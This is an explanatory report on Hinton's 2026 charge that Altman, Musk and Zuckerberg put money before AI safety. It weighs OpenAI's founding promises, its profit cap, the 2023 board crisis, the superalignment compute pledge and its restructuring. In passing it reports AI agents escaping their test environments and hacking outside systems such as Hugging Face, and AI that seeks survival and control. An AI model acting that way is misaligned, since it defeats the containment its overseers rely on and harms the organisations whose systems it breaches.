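# Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 charge that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg put money before AI safety

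## What Hinton said and how people responded

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections, so nobody has to write out its rules. Hinton did his pioneering work at the University of Toronto, where Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, studied under him. He joined Google in 2013 and has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and a Nobel Prize, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). The Nobel was the 2024 prize in physics. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has campaigned on them since.

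On November 3, 2026, the Guardian published an interview in which Hinton, 78, said that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks of AI but do not care about them and would rather have the money. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI, xAI and Meta all develop frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The charge is hard to check because it is mostly about what the three men think and want.

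### The statement and its setting

Hinton said of Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman that "they understand the risks, and they don't give a s***." He continued, "They'd rather have the money," and added, "That's my belief." The wording comes from outlets that quoted the Guardian, most fully from International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026). The asterisks are that outlet's.

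Hinton marked the charge as an opinion by ending that way. In the passage he cites no document, private conversation or particular decision by any of the three men. He has some standing to judge, because he spent ten years at Google, which competes with all three companies, and taught Sutskever, who worked beside Altman for years. But he has not worked for any of the three men, and he seems to have inferred the charge from public information.

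The charge was part of a wider warning. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton told the Guardian, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). He imagines an AI-powered attack on the energy supply that causes "a massive brownout" and takes down power grids, or the world financial system, for an extended period. It would not necessarily involve a nuclear accident. AI systems might mount the attack on their own or at the direction of malicious people. Hinton thinks the world could recover, and that the shock would make its leaders, except Donald Trump, "sit up and take notice".

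International Business Times reported that Hinton compared the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose site OpenAI's runaway AI agents hacked, to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down but did little harm outside it. Chernobyl followed seven years later. Hinton expects a much shorter gap before AI's equivalent of Chernobyl, which he forecasts by the end of 2027.

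Hinton's forecast and his charge support each other. Informing the heads of the companies might help if they were merely ignorant of the risks, but if they know and don't care, only outside pressure can change what they do. Hinton looks to governments for that pressure, and he thinks they will need a fright before they act. The charge is therefore more than an offhand insult, because it gives some support to his case for regulation.

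Hinton also told the Guardian that he is not a "doomer", slang for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain. He said that AI has tremendous potential, but that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". In the interview, he worried about more than runaway machines. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'*, published on November 4, quotes him warning of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and of "society being torn apart".

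Two days after the Guardian interview came out, Hinton went further in criticizing the men themselves, in a conversation with the London business paper City AM. He called Britain's reliance on a few American technology firms "very dangerous". Koopman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*, reports his view that the characters of some of those in charge, including these three, increase the danger. "I wouldn't buy a used car from any of them," Hinton said.

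Hinton singled out Altman, whom OpenAI's board briefly removed in 2023 with Sutskever's help. He said that Sutskever has "a strong moral compass", is a brilliant scientist and is "not so strong on political manipulation", whereas "Sam is the exact opposite". Hinton said that he too would have fired Altman, and joked that he would have waited until after a funding round.

The City AM remarks change the charge a little. An honest person can put money before safety, but saying you wouldn't trust someone to sell you a used car questions their honesty. If Hinton is right about that, the three men's public statements about safety are much weaker evidence. He is not a neutral witness on Altman and Sutskever, though, because Sutskever was his student.

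### How Hinton's criticism hardened

Hinton had been complaining about the companies' motives for some time, in milder terms. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he told Fortune in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), published on March 21. Fortune had run a version of the same article on August 15, 2025, so the remark may be more than a year older than the charge.

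In that earlier criticism, Hinton named nobody and blamed researchers as well as owners. He said researchers work on whatever problem has caught their curiosity, such as how to make a computer recognise things in images, and do not start from the question of what will become of humanity. His complaint was that hardly anyone in the business was looking far ahead. People who aren't looking ahead may not see the risk, but by November 2026 Hinton was saying that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg do see it.

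Hinton's charge does not specify what "the risks" are, but in the Fortune interview he distinguishes two kinds. People can misuse AI to make fake videos, carry out cyberattacks and, perhaps soon, create viruses. AI can also become a bad actor itself, once it is cleverer than people and wants to survive and gain more control. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He also argued that the companies are wrong to assume people will stay in control of such systems, and that developers should instead try to give AI something like a maternal instinct toward humans.

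Over the following year, most of Hinton's public statements criticized the technology and the lack of rules for it. In October 2025, he joined other scientists, politicians, celebrities and faith leaders in calling for a ban on developing "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, after incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, he warned that developers were creating "new kinds of beings" whose goals people would find harder and harder to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026). On September 16, he addressed a briefing on AI for US senators at the Capitol. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying of today's AI systems that "their main concern is not our well-being". Hinton said they pursue whatever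 goal someone has given them, and may develop subgoals that make people an obstacle.

On October 13, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined hundreds of other scientists in signing an open letter on containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the computers and permissions that its developers have given it. Reuters put the number of signatories at around 400 (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026), and CNN Chile counted 420 from more than thirty countries (*Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*). They wrote the letter after several advanced models had escaped their isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. They want an international body to set common standards for containing models that can hack, and to record every failure. They also want such breaches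 made public, according to Nichols (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

Someone could sign a letter like that without thinking ill of Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg. Even well-intentioned companies can have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, and a shared record would help them all. But under the proposal, the companies would control neither the standard nor the record, and someone who believes Hinton's charge would want that kind of remedy.

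In an interview that the Guardian published on the same day as the letter, Hinton also criticized Trump, saying that the president understands "almost nothing" about AI. By contrast, when he criticized the three executives three weeks later, he said they understood the dangers of AI but put money before safety.

### Replies and reactions

News searches found no direct reply to the charge from Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg, or from OpenAI, xAI or Meta. The searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a short social media post or a spokesman's comment. Silence would be little evidence for or against the charge, because replying would keep it in the news, and executives have reason to avoid that whether or not it is true.

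The closest thing to a reply came before the interview, when International Business Times reported Altman as saying that people must accept the bad things about AI because the benefits outweigh the costs. Hinton's charge doesn't allow for the possibility that someone could understand a risk, care about it and still think it worth taking. Altman may or may not sincerely hold that view, and his large stake in the answer means he is not the best judge of whether the risk is worth taking.

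Press coverage was mostly sympathetic, but most of it focused on other parts of the interview. TechRadar put Hinton's doubt about whether people should have developed AI at all in its headline, adding that "he's saying what we've all been thinking". Landymore, writing in a drier tone for the technology site Futurism, led with the blackout and described Hinton as "infamously cynical" about AI and as one of the most disappointed parents of all time. He also noted that AI chief executives have themselves worried about a Chernobyl-style catastrophe, though for different reasons. If they have, that supports Hinton's claim that such people know the risks, or at least some of them.

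International Business Times led with the charge and set it beside the year's security incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Those incidents show that the danger is real, but they are much weaker evidence of motive. A company can lose control of an AI system through haste, bad luck or error even if none of its leaders are indifferent to safety.

Hinton continued his warnings in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), an interview published on November 20. Kennedy, a Channel 4 News journalist, asked him whether the worst scenarios were exaggerated and whether AI might really exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," Hinton replied. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort. Kennedy remarked that people love to call Hinton a doomer and asked why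 anyone wouldn't listen to a man who had given his life to the subject. Hinton also gave the AI company Anthropic some credit for at least warning of the dangers.

### Jensen Huang's attack on Hinton's predictions

The bluntest criticism of Hinton in these months came before the charge, from Jensen Huang, whom the charge does not name. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most AI companies train their models. In September 2026 he said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Huang called the estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction "not grounded on science". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports both the attack and Hinton's answer in his October interview with the Guardian.

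Hinton replied that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you were told that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He also countered Huang's record with his own, saying that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened".

Huang therefore overstated his case by saying "all", but Hinton has been wrong before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better than they did within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists. A few safe years cannot refute a 10% to 20% chance of extinction spread over decades.

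Huang's complaint about the number's basis is harder to answer. Neither past cases nor any accepted theory yields a figure of 10% or 20%. The bus comparison works only for people who already accept that the risk from AI is large, since everyone would avoid a bus with a one-in-ten chance of crashing but everyone rides buses whose chance is one in many millions. Hinton can fairly say that nobody has shown the risk to be small, and that the stakes are unusual: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

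Huang has an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia earns more when companies build faster. But in the same podcast, he said that AI labs should not ship systems they do not control.

Strictly, none of this bears on the charge, which is about motives rather than the future. But the quarrel does expose a weakness in it. When Hinton says that the three men "understand the risks", he seems to mean that they see roughly the danger he sees. Someone who agrees with Huang has heard all of Hinton's arguments and thinks the number is invented. Such a person presses ahead without being indifferent to human life or putting money above it, because he sees little danger to weigh against the money. He may be badly wrong, but that is a different fault from the one Hinton alleges.

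### The three parts of the charge

Hinton made three claims about each man, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The claim that the men understand the risks is the easiest to test, because people leave evidence of what they know. This includes speeches, interviews, emails released in court, and their companies' safety documents. Statements a man made before he had anything to sell are stronger evidence, because a warning about AI can also advertise it by implying that the product is powerful. Still, a man who has explained a risk in detail cannot easily claim he never heard of it. It is harder to tell whether he believes the risk is large. That requires checking whether he has said the same thing over many years and to different audiences, including ones that did not want to hear it.

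Outsiders cannot observe whether Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg care about safety. They can observe how a company acts when safety conflicts with another goal, including whether it delays a model that worries its own testers, what it spends on safety, how it treats employees who raise an alarm, and whether it keeps promises that have become inconvenient. A rival explanation is that the three men may care about the danger but believe that others will build the same technology less carefully if they stop. This belief suits anyone who wants to continue, which is a reason to be suspicious of it but not proof that it is insincere.

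Showing that the three men put money before safety requires cases where one of them rejected a safer course that would have cost money. It also requires some reason to think that money was the motive. Heads of large companies want other things too, such as power, fame, victory over a particular rival, or the benefits they believe AI will bring. Musk and Zuckerberg were among the richest people alive before either had a frontier model, so more money is a less obvious motive for them than it might be for others.

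The words also allow a strong and a weak reading. Taken literally, "they don't give a s***" means that these men don't care about safety at all, and a single sincere sacrifice for safety would refute it. "They'd rather have the money" is a comparison, and it could be true of someone who cares about safety to some extent but gives it up whenever enough money is at stake. Much of the evidence that would refute the strong reading is compatible with the weak one, which is bad enough if the risk is anywhere near as large as Hinton thinks.

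Another difficulty is that Hinton accused three people, while most of the record is about what their companies did. It is easier to attribute Meta's actions to Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can overrule anyone there, but Altman answers to a board. OpenAI employees may have had to fight for a safety measure, and Altman may have learned about a lapse only afterwards.

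### Why a costly safety step tells more than a speech

A costly safety step is something a company does for safety that loses it money, time or freedom. Examples include holding back a finished model, supporting a law that would bind the company itself, and giving an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or reviews its safety work, the right to publish what it finds. Such steps are better evidence of motive than statements are, because a signal separates two kinds of people only if it is harder for one kind to send, as economists have known since Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s.

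As an invented example, suppose a leader who cares about safety has a 90% chance of giving a speech about it, and an indifferent leader has an 80% chance, because speeches please customers and politicians. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader cares should raise that to about 53% after hearing the speech. Now suppose the leader who cares has a 40% chance of delaying a profitable release on safety grounds, and the indifferent leader has a 10% chance. An observer who starts at 50% and sees the delay should move to 80%.

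By the same numbers, failing to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence than making one. If the company doesn't delay, the observer's estimate that its leader cares about safety should drop only from 50% to 40%, since even a leader who cares would often have gone ahead. The lack of sacrifice becomes strong evidence only after a company has repeatedly passed up chances to give something up for safety. A broken promise is stronger evidence than a missing sacrifice alone, because the company had already agreed to make the sacrifice and then didn't when the time came.

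In real cases, it is often unclear what a company gave up by taking a safety step, or who wanted the step. A company may say it delayed a model for safety when the model was not good enough to sell. It may pause because a court, a regulator or a furious business partner left it little choice. Or it may make a small concession to protect a larger interest, as when a firm backs a weak law to prevent a strong one. The steps that count most against the charge are those a company took early and voluntarily, at a real sacrifice.

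### The Seoul commitments

One set of promises covers all three companies in the same words, which makes it useful for comparing them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, with OpenAI, xAI and Meta among them, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules saying which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The commitments are voluntary and have eight points. The companies promised to:

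1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should take in foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work, and should consider tests by outsiders where appropriate.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Companies should check how close a model has come to a threshold, explain how they chose it and give examples of what would cross it.
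3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by guarding the trained parameters of unreleased models against theft.
4. Lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They may go on developing or releasing it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the line. In the extreme case they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
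5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and keep checking whether the safeguards are adequate.
6. Hold themselves to the first five points through internal rules, with named responsibilities and enough resources.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Details too sensitive to publish should still go to trusted bodies such as their home governments.
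8. Explain how outsiders, including governments, academics and the public, take part in judging the risks, the safety framework and the company's obedience to it, if they take part at all.

Alongside the eight points, the companies affirmed a list of current good practices. They would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to look for severe dangers, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publicly report what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are unfit for. Companies usually make that public report in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its safety tests and their results.

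A large company can write a framework, assign responsibilities and publish test results for a tiny fraction of what it spends on training a model. The fourth point could cost far more, because it could oblige a company to abandon a model on which it has already spent a fortune. But under the second point each company sets its own limit, and one that sets it high enough will never have to stop. No outside body checks whether the companies keep their commitments, there is no penalty if they don't, and they may change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly.

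Keeping these commitments may have cost a company little, so it is only weak evidence against Hinton's charge. But a company that failed to publish a framework on time, or released a frontier model without reporting its safety tests, neglected something easy that it had promised in front of two governments. It is hard to blame competition for such a failure, because the company saved so little by it.

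The fourth point also applies at a different time depending on how a company releases its models. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers if a danger emerges after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, because anyone can download the trained parameters and keep them for good, so the developer must decide whether the risk is tolerable before the first download.

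## OpenAI's founding promises and its turn to profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and by May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion. During those years, its leaders made written promises about what they would give up for safety or the public. What happened to those promises is evidence for or against Hinton's charge.

### What Altman has said about the danger

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and had no AI laboratory to promote.

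That May Altman emailed Musk to say that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics, quotes the email. Hinton signed the group's first letter in April 2025. Altman proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its staff would earn start-up-like pay if it succeeded. OpenAI's leaders have relied ever since on the argument that someone will build the technology anyway. Altman made that argument before he could profit from it, which suggests he believed it, though it also suited his ambition to be the one to build the technology.

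Altman kept warning about AI's dangers after he had a product to sell. In January 2023 he told an audience of start-up investors that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015 and took it to be about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named it. Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, also signed by Hinton, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

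Altman's tone has since become more optimistic. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) warns that AI may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he expects periods when developers must solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't mention extinction, and he calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry".

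The first part of the charge, that Altman understands the risks, is therefore well supported. Over at least eight years, he described the danger in the gravest terms to people with very different interests. It is less clear how large he now believes the danger is.

### The founding statement and the Charter

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs. As a charity, OpenAI had no owners, so nobody could take out profits and no investor could overrule the board. The board's only duty was to the charitable purpose, and state attorneys general oversaw it. Backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

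OpenAI had no obligation to generate a financial return for three years and three months, until it set up a business in March 2019. The statement offered this freedom as a reason to trust the organization, although it did not say that OpenAI would stay a charity forever, a point OpenAI's lawyers have stressed.

OpenAI made its most demanding promise in the Charter it published in April 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within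 two years.

Keeping that promise would be a hugely costly safety step, since OpenAI would have to abandon its own business to help a rival. But OpenAI has plenty of room to avoid ever keeping it, because it judges for itself whether a rival is close to AGI and has sound values, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such help, because former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, but OpenAI competes with it fiercely.

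The promise remains in the published Charter, but Altman left it out of his April 2026 principles, which state only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding. Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise, because there is no proof that the situation it applies to has arisen.

### The cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees shares in its success. The nonprofit's board controlled it. OpenAI said that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that money while protecting the mission.

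The cap limited first-round investors' total returns to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples later. An investor who put in $10 million and whose share of the profits came to $3 billion would keep $1 billion, and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Hundredfold returns are so rare that the cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

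OpenAI built other safeguards into the company:

- Investors and employees signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company.
- Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also wrote that it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. This statement described its plans and was not a binding promise. OpenAI began selling access to its models the next year.

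### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) used their power over the company to dismiss Altman. In their announcement, they gave the reason that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but did not accuse him of a specific lie or mention safety.

The dismissal lasted five days. No investor or employee had the formal power to overrule the directors, but Microsoft, the largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many of them stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned on November 22, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

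Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic while Altman was out. The merger did not happen, but the discussion is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to fulfilling the Charter's promise to help a rival.

The directors later gave fuller reasons for dismissing Altman. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever's testimony revealed a 52-page memo he had written for the other directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its material came secondhand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Toner and McCauley also testified about the dismissal at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit,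 according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account of Altman's removal. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

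The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because both center on trust. The episode is therefore better evidence about Altman's honesty than about whether he prefers money to safety. Toner's complaint about safety processes is the exception, because if she is right, the people whose job was to put the mission first could not tell whether the company was doing so.

### The 20% pledge and the departures of 2024

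In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. This is hard because human trainers correct today's models by judging their answers, and nobody can reliably judge work that is beyond them. OpenAI promised the team a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

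The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be only 2% of the new total. The company also meant to spread that amount over four years. Half a dozen people told the journalist Jeremy Kahn of Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year plan, and moved its work into other groups.

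The team's two leaders, Leike and Sutskever, left at the same time. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever was kinder, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it neared AGI. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, and those who did could lose shares they had already earned. After Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them,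 and OpenAI dropped them. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. Hinton endorsed the letter, so he knew of OpenAI insiders' complaints more than two years before he made the charge. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

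Not everyone who left was protesting. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He said he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Computing power was scarce throughout the company after ChatGPT's success, so a refusal to provide it does not necessarily mean that Altman didn't care about safety.

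Still, the pledge is the best evidence in OpenAI's early record that its leaders put money before safety, as the claim goes. They chose the figure themselves, announced it while recruiting safety researchers and, by Kahn's account, gave the computing power to other work when it ran short.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control and run charitable projects in health, education and science. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is registered, could have sued to stop this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI gave up the plan to remove the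 nonprofit's oversight during a review that lasted more than a year. OpenAI completed a different conversion on October 28, 2025.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old company, the first proposal and the outcome. The main differences are these:

| | Capped-profit company, from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
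| Mission before profit | Always | Not required | Required for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Approval of safety decisions; appointment of directors |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | None | None |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
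| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | Only through its safety and appointment powers |

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In exchange, it lost its claim to everything above the caps. It is better off if OpenAI does fairly well, but may be much worse off if OpenAI creates the vast wealth that the caps were meant for. Outsiders cannot calculate the net effect because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps or the full terms of the extra shares. *Not For Private Gain* also raises the concern that rewarding the Foundation for a tenfold rise gives it a reason to favor speed over caution.

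On paper, the Foundation kept substantial powers. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. The company must publish the Charter, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

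Shareholders also gained the power to dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, but they could use this power to gradually remove directors they thought too cautious. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors at any time, but most of them were its own directors. When the conversion took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and OpenAI agreed that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

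Weissman's claim is a little strong, since the old board did dismiss the chief executive, but the outcome of that attempt rather supports him. The first proposal is better evidence of motive than the final terms. OpenAI's leaders asked for a company without the nonprofit's control, and accepted the safety powers after two attorneys general insisted. Not For Private Gain counts twenty such concessions, which make the company safer but are poor evidence that Altman wanted them.

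### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, saying Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to enrich themselves. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury. OpenAI's side answered that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control.

The trial evidence embarrassed both OpenAI and Musk. Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, and in private notes from 2017 he had asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after the other founders rejected his bids to take control of it or merge it with Tesla. By the time of the trial he also owned a competitor, xAI. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, which is evidence against greed as his motive, but he made that request only weeks before the trial.

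In September 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would run a for-profit OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They suspected him of political ambition and did not mention money. In the same email, they told Musk that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Hinton's charge leaves out the desire for power, which on this evidence drove the quarrel at least as much as money did.

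On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jury did not rule on the accusations, as The Decoder (2026) reported, so no court has decided whether Altman betrayed the charity. Musk announced that he would appeal. The judge indicated that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

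### Did safety need the money?

OpenAI's main defense is that it can make AI safe only if it works at the frontier, and that no charity can raise the money this work requires. Its Charter already contains the first half of the argument: "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers said it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The record strongly supports this for the step OpenAI took in 2019. Donors gave about an eighth of what they had committed, and even the full $1 billion would have covered only a small part of what OpenAI went on to spend. Musk wrote to the other founders in December 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". People who left OpenAI over safety reached the same conclusion about capital. Anthropic's founders set up a public benefit corporation with outside investors, and Sutskever raised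 billions of dollars for his own company, Safe Superintelligence. This does not prove that OpenAI had to be at the frontier, but its leaders were not alone in thinking so.

The defense is weaker for the removal of the profit cap. In September 2025 OpenAI said the change would let it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission", and investors had made some of their money conditional on a conversion. But OpenAI had already raised more than $10 billion with the cap in place, and its leaders had agreed to those conditions. They may have needed to loosen the cap to raise the far larger sums they wanted next, but it is harder to see why they had to abolish it, unless investors would accept no limit at all.

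The defense fails for the proposal to end the nonprofit's control, because the attorneys general made OpenAI keep that control over safety and investors still put money in. The Foundation's 26% stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the conversion, and seven months later it was valued at $852 billion. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

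A shortage of capital also does not excuse the failure to honor the 20% pledge. OpenAI had already secured that computing power when it made the pledge, and its leaders only had to decide which teams would use it.

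## OpenAI's runaway agents, paused training and shelved model in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers as well as answering questions, broke into other organizations' computers. The company paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. These events are a better test of whether Altman cares about the risks than OpenAI's corporate history, because the danger had become real and caution slowed the company down.

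### What OpenAI had promised

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks its models' ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research, including work on the models themselves. The framework is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

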